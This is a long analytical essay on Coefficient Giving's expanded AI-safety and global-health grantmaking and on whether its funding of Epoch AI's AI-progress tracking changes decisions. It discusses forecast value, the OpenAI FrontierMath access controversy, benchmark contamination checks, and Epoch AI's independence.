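In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025, by making larger grants with fewer approvals. A typical grant now needs the active agreement of only one person besides the main investigator. The funder gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also took just 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its new programme, Project Tailwind, looks for people who could found AI safety organisations, especially among the staff of frontier AI companies.

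The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking says her timelines for transformative AI have shortened, largely because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, the unprecedented growth of AI companies' revenue, and her own daily use of AI. She also cites the many experts who now expect transformative AI sooner. The expected arrival of new donors is a separate reason to spend faster. Outsiders can check some of these reasons much more easily than others.

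Berger's letter relies most clearly on measured trends. He had long been somewhat sceptical of his colleagues' concern about AI, and each year he had half expected progress to slow. In March he wrote that Epoch AI's capabilities index showed no sign of slowing, that METR's time horizons appeared to be growing faster, and that rapid progress now looked like the default. He was right about the index, but part of METR's apparent acceleration may have come from the change in its tasks. Berger acknowledged that extending past trends in this way can drive financial bubbles.

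Outsiders can follow revenue too, but it is a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive. Personal use is the hardest reason to assess, because a grantmaker who works with AI every day will notice improvements that no benchmark covers but may also misjudge them, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

The expected donors are mostly people who would become rich if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that the two offerings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the donors gave away 10% of that each year, they would give about $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends annually. Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much of it would come through Coefficient Giving. The argument for spending now is that organisations need time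 to hire and plan before they can use such sums. That argument would hold even if timelines were long, so the growth of the AI budget can't all be evidence of shorter timelines.

More capable models have also created more work to fund. In early 2025, the technical safety team concluded that better models were making AI safety experiments more practical, and that a lack of money and people was now holding the field back more than a lack of ideas. It increased its giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. A funder could make this change without predicting when transformative AI will arrive.

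Coefficient Giving plans for more than one AI timeline. Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams each cover a theme and hedge across different timelines. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking also thinks that "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines". If that is right, the forecasts affect the speed of giving more than the choice of most grants, which limits the damage if they are wrong. A large AI budget is therefore weak evidence of how confident the funder is in any particular date.

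### The billion dollars for global health

Funding for bed nets and vaccines has also increased, partly because of AI. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective global health programmes, directed $418 million in grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving had promised $175 million for 2026 to the programmes GiveWell recommends. In July it raised this to $1 billion, nearly doubling what it had committed to them over the previous decade. GiveWell expects its total grants for 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

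In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving ranks its reasons for the gift. The most important is that it expects much more money for global health in later years, from Good Ventures and others. Progress in AI is a "secondary factor", and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster comes third.

The first reason depends on diminishing returns. Suppose a funder has $2 billion to give over two years, and other donors will give nothing in the first year and $2 billion in the second. If each extra dollar in a year does less good than the last, the money does the most good when both years get $2 billion, so the funder should give everything in the first year. If the other donors never appear, the funder would have done more good by giving $1 billion each year.

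The secondary reason is that a dollar for global health is worth more now than it would be after transformative AI, which, if it goes well, could make the world much richer and leave far fewer people needing this kind of help. Two of the leaders involved generally accept this argument, though they expect transformative AI at different times. The argument also suits many of the programmes GiveWell recommends, since a vaccination can save a child's life within a few years, whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

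AI probably also accounts for much of the first reason, and so explains more of the gift than its second place in the ranking suggests. The announcement says that the expected funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets" without naming them, but shares in AI companies fit the description, and Smith's article connects the coming wave of donations mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Data on AI capabilities can't predict the price of those shares well, because models can keep improving while competition between developers drives down profits and valuations.

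Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the expected funding as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the portion of that share that goes to global health and wellbeing. If each could be half or double the best guess, the product could be anywhere from an eighth to eight times the central estimate. Coefficient Giving thinks the funding is as likely to be much larger than it anticipates as to be low or zero, and calls the current increase a one-off surge.

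To speed up its giving, Coefficient Giving halved the minimum cost-effectiveness it requires of global health and wellbeing grants, so it will now pay about $100 for an extra year of healthy life, up from about $50. If the new donors arrive, they would have funded the best remaining programmes anyway, and giving early will have saved lives sooner. If they don't, some of this year's money will have gone to programmes about half as cost-effective as those it could have funded later.

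### Should other grantmakers plan for AI?

In *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, Chris Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, criticizes grantmakers outside AI for preparing for AI wealth but not for AI itself. He thinks there is at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years, citing shorter forecasts, the Hugging Face attack and METR's difficulty in measuring the latest models, among other evidence. He is about 70% confident in some version of his thesis.

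His first suggestion is to favour grants that would still be useful if AI arrived soon. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, for example, the science may stop being the main obstacle, and rules about selling the product may matter more. Work on regulation then becomes a better investment. The advice is also useful to funders who expect AI to take longer, because cultivated meat will need approval whenever the science succeeds.

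Conrad also wants grantmakers to look for projects whose payoff would be perhaps 10 to 100 times their usual standard if AI arrived soon. A project that achieves 10 times the standard in that case and nothing otherwise is worth funding if the chance of AI arriving soon is above 10%. At 100 times, a 1% chance is enough, and most experts' timelines would imply at least that. The argument therefore depends less on when AI arrives than on whether such projects exist, and Conrad offers no estimate of the payoff for any particular one.

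He compares the situation with the 2024 American election. He says funders in global health and climate knew that Donald Trump had about a 50% chance of winning but did too little to prepare for cuts to foreign aid and climate spending. The comparison supports planning for a likely shock, but it is less useful for deciding how to plan for this one, because the election had a fixed date and few possible outcomes.

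One reader, emillindberg, thought the strongest part of the argument was its emphasis on projects that make sense under both short and long timelines, since this doesn't require grantmakers to predict correctly when AGI will arrive. Another, Dicentra, found it strange that someone could become convinced transformative AI is near and not consider switching fields. Conrad agreed that grantmakers should consider switching, but replied that most know their own field best and might be worse at AI grantmaking than someone hired from an AI nonprofit. He admitted that his proposal might still be a form of denial.

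His reply is a good reason for a specialist in meat alternatives to stay in that job. But a donor can move money to AI safety without moving the specialist, so how much money the job should control is a separate question. The answer depends on how much good the next dollar would do in each field, which a shorter timeline changes for both.

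## Why pay for this research, and does it change decisions?

Coefficient Giving also pays for some of the data behind its forecasts. In 2026 it announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, money it could have given to AI safety researchers or spent on bed nets. The grant is worthwhile only if better information leads people to do something more useful than they otherwise would.

Supporters of this research offer several theories of impact, which are chains of steps by which they expect the work to lead to better outcomes. Even a chain of plausible steps can be unreliable. If four steps each have a 70% chance of working, independently of one another, the whole chain has only a 24% chance of working.

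| Reason to pay | Steps | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Better grants and research | Data improve forecasts, funders and researchers choose different projects, and those projects do more good | Choosing different projects |
| Better decisions by everyone | Researchers publish facts, many people learn them, and those people decide better on average | Deciding better |
| Facts that opposed camps trust | A neutral group publishes data, both sides accept them, and the two sides agree on better policies | Agreeing on policies |
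| Early warning | Frequent measurements reveal a change, somebody notices in time, and that person acts | Acting |
| A public good | Many people benefit from the data, none of them would pay the full cost, and donors fill the gap | Filling a gap that nobody else would have filled |

### Where the chains are weak

Epoch AI initially aimed to improve grants and research. In 2022 it wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, because it thought grantmakers, policy-makers and technical researchers needed to know this to choose a strategy. Its *2022 impact report* added the aim of finding out how people can influence AI progress.

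Katja Grace of AI Impacts described how the expected speed of AI progress could affect planning in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021). If AI is likely to improve explosively, people may have to prepare beforehand for anything they want to happen afterwards, while slower progress would call for a different plan.

In a March 2022 AI Impacts essay, Grace argued that extra effort would do more good in understanding the situation than in trying to change it. She thought the work could be valuable even if AI turned out not to be a huge threat, because the many capable people trying to reduce the risk could move to other problems. This is a good argument for research whose result nobody knows in advance. But that benefit depends on those people believing reassuring evidence about a danger they have built their careers on, and then changing jobs.

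Sometimes a funder knows what it wants to support but can't find anyone to do the work. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that housed Epoch AI in its early years, had long focused on helping grantmakers and charities make better decisions. By 2022 it had concluded that research was often not the main thing missing. For some of the most promising opportunities, no suitable organisation existed to use the money, so it started helping to launch projects itself.

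Sevilla argues that people who know more will decide better on average. This argument covers many more decisions, but it is harder to check. A donor who gave Epoch AI a token amount through Manifund, a platform for funding projects, found it convincing overall. The donor thought good information helped technology policy but was far from enough to fix it. They were less confident that Epoch AI's work reached the right people, and expected it to add less for the leading AI companies, which already know more than most. Even the right readers can use an outdated figure, as the Institute for Progress did with METR's doubling time.

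Epoch AI makes no policy recommendations, which may help people with opposite aims to trust its data. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI wrote that the organization is "highly trusted by all camps" and that she had heard it praised in federal policy circles in Washington. Her comment is evidence that opposing sides accept the same numbers, but they can still want different laws. For example, both sides might accept the projection that 235 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. One could then call for a higher legal threshold because the law would cover too many developers, while the other could welcome the wider coverage.

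Whether this research gives early warning depends on what researchers measure. Epoch AI can track data centers during construction, before anyone can train a model there. Capability scores arrive much later. Epoch AI says its capabilities index helped it identify a possible acceleration around April 2024, but it introduced the index only in October 2025, 18 months later. The delay should be shorter next time because the index now exists, though researchers will still need several new models to tell a trend from a single jump.

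False alarms make it harder to act. Suppose a dangerous acceleration has a 10% chance of starting in a given year. An alarm detects it 80% of the time, but also goes off in 20% of the years without one. When the alarm goes off, the chance of a real acceleration is

0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%

A 31% chance can easily justify inexpensive precautions, such as more frequent testing, but a government would find it much harder to justify stopping an industry over a warning that is wrong more than two times in three.

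Donors should pay for this research instead of users because published datasets are public goods. One reader's use of a dataset leaves just as much for the next. Suppose a dataset costs $1 million and is worth $10,000 to each of 200 organisations. Together they would gain $2 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Epoch AI could charge for access, but many journalists, academics and small think tanks would go without.

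Markets do supply some of the data. Artificial Analysis sells benchmark results, and Epoch AI has used private work to pay for public data. For Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, Epoch AI analysed AI models of biological sequences, delivered a short private report, and published the data. Its income from such work seems to be small compared with donations. It raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators in 2025, and the large donations it lists for that year total nearly $10 million. Without donors, it would probably have to shrink a lot or keep more of its work private.

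### How much is a forecast worth?

A funder can estimate what it should pay for a forecast by comparing its decisions with and without it:

value of information = expected payoff with the information − expected payoff without it

In both cases the funder chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, given what it knows. Information that would never change the choice has no value for that decision, however interesting or accurate it is.

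Suppose a funder can choose between one portfolio of grants suited to short timelines and another suited to long ones. A portfolio pays 100 if it matches the true timeline and 40 if it does not. With even odds, either portfolio has an expected payoff of 70. Now suppose the funder can get a forecast that is right 70% of the time, whichever timeline is true. Following it gives

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82

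The forecast is therefore worth 12. A perfect one would be worth 30.

The funder may also have a third option, a hedge with a payoff of 90 whichever timeline is true. The funder would then choose the hedge and ignore the 70% forecast, because following the forecast has an expected payoff of only 82. Following a forecast with accuracy a has an expected payoff of 40 + 60a, which exceeds 90 only if a is above 5/6, or about 83%.

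| Accuracy of the forecast | Payoff from following it | Value without a hedge | Value with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 82 | 12 | 0 |
| 83.3% | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 94 | 24 | 4 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 | 10 |

Small improvements in a forecast can also be worthless. Raising the accuracy from 70% to 75% adds three points without the hedge but nothing with it. But if the hedge were worth 80 points instead of 90, a forecast would need to be right only 67% of the time to beat it, and the 70% forecast would add two points.

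Nobody knows how accurate timeline forecasts are, since transformative AI has not arrived, so a funder can't use their accuracy to work out what the research is worth. But it can estimate how much the research would have to improve other grants to justify its cost. The first year of Epoch AI's new grant equals about 2.3% of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. If the money would otherwise have gone to typical grants in these areas, Epoch AI's data must make the rest of that spending about 2.3% more effective to justify the grant.

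In the example without a hedge, the forecast raised the payoff by 17%, so the grant would break even if about one dollar in seven involved a choice like that one. Benefits to governments and other funders lower the share needed. But Coefficient Giving could already use the data Epoch AI had published, so the new grant's value comes only from the additional data and updates.

### Do timelines change what people should do?

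A common objection to research on AI timelines is that it rarely changes the best plan. Someone may want to train safety researchers or campaign for a pause in AI development whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2040. If one more forecast update would overturn a plan, the plan may have been too fragile anyway. In the example, people who make this objection believe they have a hedge that pays 90.

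By Coefficient Giving's own account, most of its AI grants are worth making whether timelines are short or long. But such a grant can still be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the best spending rate differs severalfold between short and long timelines, so a funder that has hedged well in choosing what to support may still have no hedge for how fast to spend.

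A forecast is also more valuable when it moves a funder's estimate well past the point where the best choice changes. In the earlier example, the quick and slow projects were equally good if transformative AI had a 40% chance of arriving within five years. A forecast that doubled the chance from 10% to 20% would still leave the slow project better. Moving from 35% to 45% would change the choice, but the gain would be small because the two projects are almost equally good near 40%.

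For people who work on policy, that point may be an election. If powerful AI arrives before January 2029, the current American administration will make the main decisions about it. The difference between a likely date of 2028 and one of 2030 therefore matters a great deal to someone deciding which politicians to brief, while the difference between 2045 and 2047 hardly matters.

In 2021 a reader raised a version of the objection with Ajeya Cotra, who had written the biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The reader suspected that even if everyone were persuaded to move their median forecast from 2050 to 2032, it would matter little, because people choose what to work on mostly for other reasons, such as job fit. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, replied that the difference would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities. She accepted that it might have surprisingly little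 effect on many individual careers, but thought many people, especially those early in their careers, should change their plans substantially.

Cotra was less optimistic that research would settle such disagreements. She distinguished disagreements where one person knows more facts, where one has a more detailed model, and where people weigh the same considerations differently. Facts and better models often change minds in the first two cases. But in her experience, most large and lasting disagreements about timelines came from different intuitions, which took long conversations to change.

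She probably underestimated the value of facts, because much of the error in her own forecast came from one measurable number, the rate of algorithmic progress. People who distrust a model's structure can still reject it, but for those who accept it, measurements can move the forecast date by about a decade, as newer data did in Davidson's model.

Cotra also warned that new developments in 2022 would probably make facts gathered in 2021 obsolete. This supports paying for continuous tracking instead of a single large study. It also means that each update has to reach people soon enough to affect their next decision.

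### What funders have paid

Coefficient Giving's published record of its support for Epoch AI seems to start with three large grants. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1.96 million in June 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended another $6.9 million in 2023, slightly more than the $6.07 million Epoch AI had been trying to raise over two years. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* adds $4.1 million over two years.

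These come to $13 million. Coefficient Giving described the new $68 million as more than double its previous four years of support, which would be an odd way to describe a fivefold increase. The list in Epoch AI's *Funders* is longer and makes sense of the description:

| Date in Epoch AI's list | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
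| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | Compute |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |

The eight grants before October 2026 total $25.1 million, and $68 million is 2.7 times that. The October entry is almost exactly a third of $68 million, so it is presumably the first of three yearly payments and not an additional grant. The largest grant missing from the shorter record is the $8.5 million grant from April 2025.

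The two records also date the $4.1 million grant differently, with Good Ventures giving February 2025 and Epoch AI listing it under April 2024. Epoch AI's date fits its accounts better, because adding the grant to the other donations it lists for 2025 would give about $14 million, well above the $10.3 million it says it raised that year. The February date may be when the funder entered the grant in its records, but neither organisation explains the difference.

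The new grant increases Epoch AI's yearly funding much more than the totals suggest. Epoch AI received an average of about $5.8 million a year from Coefficient Giving from June 2022 to October 2026, and will now receive almost four times that each year. In January 2026, it was raising $3 million and said it could productively use another $10 million, and the first payment is larger than both amounts combined. Coefficient Giving expects Epoch AI to use the money to roughly triple its capacity, expand its benchmarks and data, and start new work on the economics of AI.

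AI Impacts has received far less. *AI Impacts — General Support* records $364,893 from Open Philanthropy in June 2022, and the funder later gave $345,000 for a survey of experts. The two grants total about 3% of the earlier grants to Epoch AI. If the survey grant funded the 2023 edition, which paid 2,778 respondents about $50 each, around $139,000 went to respondents and the whole survey cost about $124 per response. That is cheap for evidence that a RAND report still cited in 2026, although the answers became outdated quickly.

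METR's support is harder to compare in dollars because some of it is free access to AI companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR. In 2025, METR paid Epoch AI to help build a benchmark of long software projects, so adding the two organisations' budgets together would count that money twice.

### What the impact reports show

Epoch AI counted 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports in 2025, and 987,000 active users of its website. It had 4.3 times as many users as the year before, while its spending rose by about 70%, to $5 million. At least some of the growth in users must come from the general rise in interest in AI, so a better comparison would be with the growth of similar websites that year.

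The count of mentions is less reliable. Epoch AI describes 107 mentions as double the 2024 figure, which implies about 54 in 2024, but its *2024 Impact Report* gives more than 200. Either Epoch AI made its definition of "notable" much stricter or one of the figures is wrong. The figures for website users, linking sites and spending agree between the two reports, so the problem seems limited to the mentions.

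Some of the citations come from people who make important decisions or advise those who do. Epoch AI's 2025 report lists mentions by the Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency, and according to its 2024 report, the US Congressional Budget Office discussed one of its studies. These mentions are good evidence that its work reaches governments. They don't show whether it changed a decision, because an official can cite research to support a policy already chosen. More influential uses of the data may also go uncited.

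Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* claims "a direct impact on government policies" that year. Its examples include consultations with a British ministry and the European Commission's research centre, a British government paper that discussed Epoch AI's work, and evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. These show that officials asked for and received information, but Epoch AI does not identify a policy that would have been different without its work.

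For its 2025 report, Epoch AI surveyed people who use its work and printed ten of their replies. Six mainly describe reading, trusting or citing its data. Two, from Muehlhauser at Coefficient Giving and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, describe using the data in forecasts. The remaining two come closest to describing a decision. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center wrote that a report on Germany's AI computing capacity relied heavily on Epoch AI's data, and that the report informed conversations with senior policymakers. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company uses a method it developed with Epoch AI to understand its internal models, and that this supports many kinds of decisions.

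None of the ten people quoted names a decision that would have gone the other way without Epoch AI's research. Epoch AI also chose which replies to print and didn't say how many people answered, so readers can't tell whether these ten are typical. The same testimonials could have appeared even if 100 people had replied and 90 had seen no effect on their work.

Even a complete set of honest replies would not show what people would have done without the data. Lifland's team used the capabilities index to estimate the rate of software progress. Without it, the team might have taken a similar rate from another source, in which case the index made hardly any difference. Or the team might have guessed and been badly wrong, in which case the index made a large difference. Lifland could have written the same sentence in either case.

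Payment is stronger evidence than praise that a client values research, because the client gives something up. Epoch AI completed 13 paid research projects and consultations in 2025, for clients that included government bodies and investors. But the price reflects what the work is worth to the client, which can be much more or less than its value to everyone else. An investor may pay for a forecast that only helps it beat other investors, and an AI company may pay for an evaluation because it expects to advertise a good score.

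Coefficient Giving's renewal is similar but weaker evidence. Muehlhauser, who described using the data in its forecasts, was one of the two grantmakers who recommended the $68 million. He knows better than outsiders whether the data helped. But a grantmaker spends a foundation's money, not his own, and can overestimate how much the information he likes to read has changed his decisions.

### A better test

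A more convincing test would record decisions before people saw the data. A funder could ask its grantmakers to write down how much they would give each applicant, show them a new set of measurements, and then ask again to see which grants changed and by how much. Some grantmakers might change their answers just because they were asked twice, so a randomly chosen half should see the measurements only after giving their second answer.

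Such an experiment would not need to be very large if the data had a large effect. Suppose 5% of decisions change when people don't see the data and 15% change when they do. Researchers would need about 140 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the data raised the share only to 10%, they would need about 430 in each group.

A changed decision may not be a better one. To find out, the funder would have to wait a few years and compare the grants it changed with those it left alone, preferably using judges who did not know which were which. The Forecasting Research Institute could test an earlier step much sooner, namely whether new data improve forecasts. It could show new Epoch AI data to half of its monthly panel and compare the accuracy of the two halves' short-range forecasts.

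Experiments would miss the rare decisions that may matter most, such as whether to pass a law, because those decisions can't be repeated. An investigator could instead compare drafts from before and after officials saw the evidence, and ask the people who lost the argument what decided it. Their account would be more credible than a testimonial because they have less reason to flatter the researchers.

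Funders can also check whether research would change their decisions before they pay for it. In January 2026 Epoch AI offered to investigate several subjects for about three months each if someone funded the work. One was whether the cost of running AI at a given level of capability will keep falling as fast as it has. A funder could first write down what it would do if the cost kept falling and if the decline stopped. If it would do the same thing in both cases, the investigation wouldn't help it decide, though the work might still be worth paying for if the result would change what a government or another funder does.

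## Can tracking AI progress do harm or lose its independence?

Data on AI progress can lead to worse decisions. For example, companies might respond to a chart of AI progress by racing each other. The organisation that made the chart might also come to depend on the companies it measures. Several of these objections come from people who support the work.

### Does publicity speed up the race?

The donor who gave Epoch AI a token amount on Manifund worried that good data might convince more people that AI is worth racing for, as scaling laws did by showing how predictably models improve with more compute. The donor also worried that data might show competitors that they are behind, which would give them a reason to hurry.

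The donor's reply to the first worry is that most people who could join the race already believe AI is important. That is convincing in late 2026, when Anthropic alone is spending on compute at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. But an investor who believes AI is important still has to decide whether the next data center is worth building, and a trend line can affect that decision. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that Wall Street investors study METR's chart and that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest time horizon. It also links hundreds of billions of dollars in spending to hopes that the line will keep rising. But it gives no example of an investment that depended on the chart, and developers have their own tests, so the effect may be small.

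On the second worry, the donor points out that the leader also learns that it is ahead, and compares this with the Cold War "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because of secret aerial photographs, but he did not publish them, so the belief survived the election. By September 1961, American intelligence had estimated from satellite photographs that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles.

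This supports the donor's argument up to a point. The United States had a reason to build faster while it wrongly believed it was behind, and better data removed that reason. But the country kept building after it knew it was ahead. It had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in place by 1967, although the Air Force had wanted more. A senior Pentagon official publicly described the American lead in October 1961, and a year later the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. Many historians think it did so partly to make up for its shortage of long-range missiles.

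The history therefore gives little reason to expect a leader to slow down, and some reason to expect its rival to speed up. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei's data center at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 could reassure an American official and alarm a Chinese one. AI companies probably know much of this already, so new data would mostly affect governments and investors. Nobody has measured how either group reacts to such data.

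### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A hard benchmark can speed up AI development by giving developers a target. This concern was especially strong for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark, because one developer paid for it and owns most of the math problems in it.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could see the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

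Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. Epoch AI received permission shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model with a score of just over 25% on the benchmark. Other models had scored below 2%. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not the ownership or the access to solutions. Both became public in January 2025, after a contractor on the project published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong.

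The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to email about the problems. The contractor thought most of them believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to disclose the partnership. The contract explains why the public announcement came late, but it did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI says it told only those who asked.

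Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader told Epoch AI to get that in writing, and a contributor replied that nobody could easily check a written promise either. OpenAI could also benefit without training on the problems. A developer that can run a test whenever it likes can try it on many experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. It learns much less if Epoch AI only tests each finished model. An OpenAI employee said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This is plausible because OpenAI presented o3 soon after the problems were created, but the statement does not cover later models.

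The affair damaged trust. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes in its headline Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about human-level AI, on how OpenAI had presented o3. Epoch AI later accepted that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath scores of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI had also run the o3 test itself. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was honest but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished the holdout set and tested the model. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 released in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. OpenAI's 25% score probably came from a version that used more computing power, according to a TechCrunch report carried by BusinessGhana. The difference therefore does not show that OpenAI lied, but it does show why an independent benchmark is not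 enough if the developer runs the test and chooses the settings.

### What the holdout can show

If OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions it has than on the others. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 unpublished problems in the three easier tiers. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions, and had not seen the other 20. Together with the earlier results in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, this allows three comparisons:

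| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and found that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. But the check is too weak to rule out a substantial advantage. In the easier tiers, OpenAI's model scored ten points higher on problems for which the company had the solutions. With only 53 held-out problems, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −5 to +25 points.

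The held-out problems in Tier 4 were probably easier than the others. If the two sets had been equally hard for GPT-5.2 Pro, a gap at least as large as the one in the table would have arisen by chance only about 3% of the time. This difference in difficulty could hide an advantage on the other problems.

Testing other companies' models on the same two sets would help show whether access to the solutions raised OpenAI's scores. Suppose a Google model scored 20% on the problems OpenAI has and 50% on the holdout, while an OpenAI model scored 40% and 50%. The models would have done equally well on problems neither company had seen, so access to the solutions could explain OpenAI's lead on the others.

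The concern matters less for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, solving 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, so it must have solved nearly all of the held-out ones too.

Secrecy also made mistakes harder to find. The corrected edition, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, came out 19 months after the benchmark's announcement. Publishing the problems might have helped mathematicians catch many of the errors sooner, but it would also have given developers access to the problems.

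### What Epoch AI changed

In June 2025 Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access, for example by publishing a benchmark or charging every company for use. It also promised to tell all contributors who was paying and to name the funders when it released a benchmark. These commitments address most of what went wrong, but they came too late for FrontierMath, where OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected edition.

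According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, a newer benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve, and a computer program checks each proposed solution. The solutions can't leak to companies in advance because nobody has them. A developer could still train a model to do well on the benchmark by using the same kind of program to reward it, though any problem the model solved would add to mathematics.

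FrontierMath probably did little to speed up AI. One LessWrong reader estimated that it cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and OpenAI could easily have paid mathematicians directly. But some might have refused to work for OpenAI, or asked for more money than they would accept from a nonprofit. In that case, Epoch AI's reputation helped OpenAI get work that would have been harder to buy directly.

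### From measuring AI to building it

In April 2025, three months after his apology, Besiroglu announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Three other Epoch AI employees left to found it with him. Mechanize makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data for AI agents. Measuring AI is good preparation for this business because developers can use automatically scored tasks to test or train a model.

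*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) describes the backlash. According to the Arab Times, Besiroglu estimated the market's size by adding up everyone's wages, and a director at Epoch AI joked that a "comms crisis" was just the birthday present they had wanted. Some supporters of AI safety feared a repeat of Anthropic, which people with ties to effective altruism founded and which became a leading developer.

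Epoch AI replied that it does not exist to incubate companies and that people with different beliefs about AI will naturally leave to do different things. Marius Hobbhahn, another of its founders, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Epoch AI's staff disagree about whether faster progress would be good for the world, and the organisation calls itself "decidedly neutral" on the question. It will take on projects whether they speed up or slow down AI, as long as their main purpose is to inform the public.

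An organisation that tracks AI progress with a neutral purpose can still affect how fast AI develops. A donor who gives to Epoch AI to reduce the risks of AI should consider the possibility that it trains people who later speed up development. Two new organisations are too few to show whether the overall effect is helpful or harmful. Epoch AI could try to prevent another Mechanize by hiring only people who want slower progress, but it would then lose some of the trust that makes its data useful.

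### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's grants made up about 83% of the $10.3 million that Epoch AI raised in 2025, going by the dates in Epoch AI's list of funders. If Epoch AI's other income stays the same, the first payment of the new grant will raise that share to about 93%.

A funder this large can have influence without interfering. Staff know the funder takes the risks of AI seriously, and they may prefer projects they expect it to like. Two of the four board members Epoch AI named in January 2026 also have ties to the funder. Ajeya Cotra wrote her biological anchors report for it, and Tom Davidson wrote his takeoff model there. None of this shows that anyone has changed a result. Some of Epoch AI's findings, such as its failure to find a model that worked as well as an employee, fit slow progress better than fast progress.

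Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than pressure, because people who read the same work and talk every week can easily all miss the same mistake. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe a community with a strong common culture and close relations with its main donors, and cite the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Two groups in this community, METR and the AI Futures Project, work one floor apart in Berkeley, and the AI Futures Project bases forecasts on METR's time horizons.

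Epoch AI has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks. Its other clients include the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater and the EU's AI Office, so a regulator and the companies it regulates have bought advice from the same nonprofit. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers regular clients answers within 24 hours, so an investor could get useful analysis before the public does.

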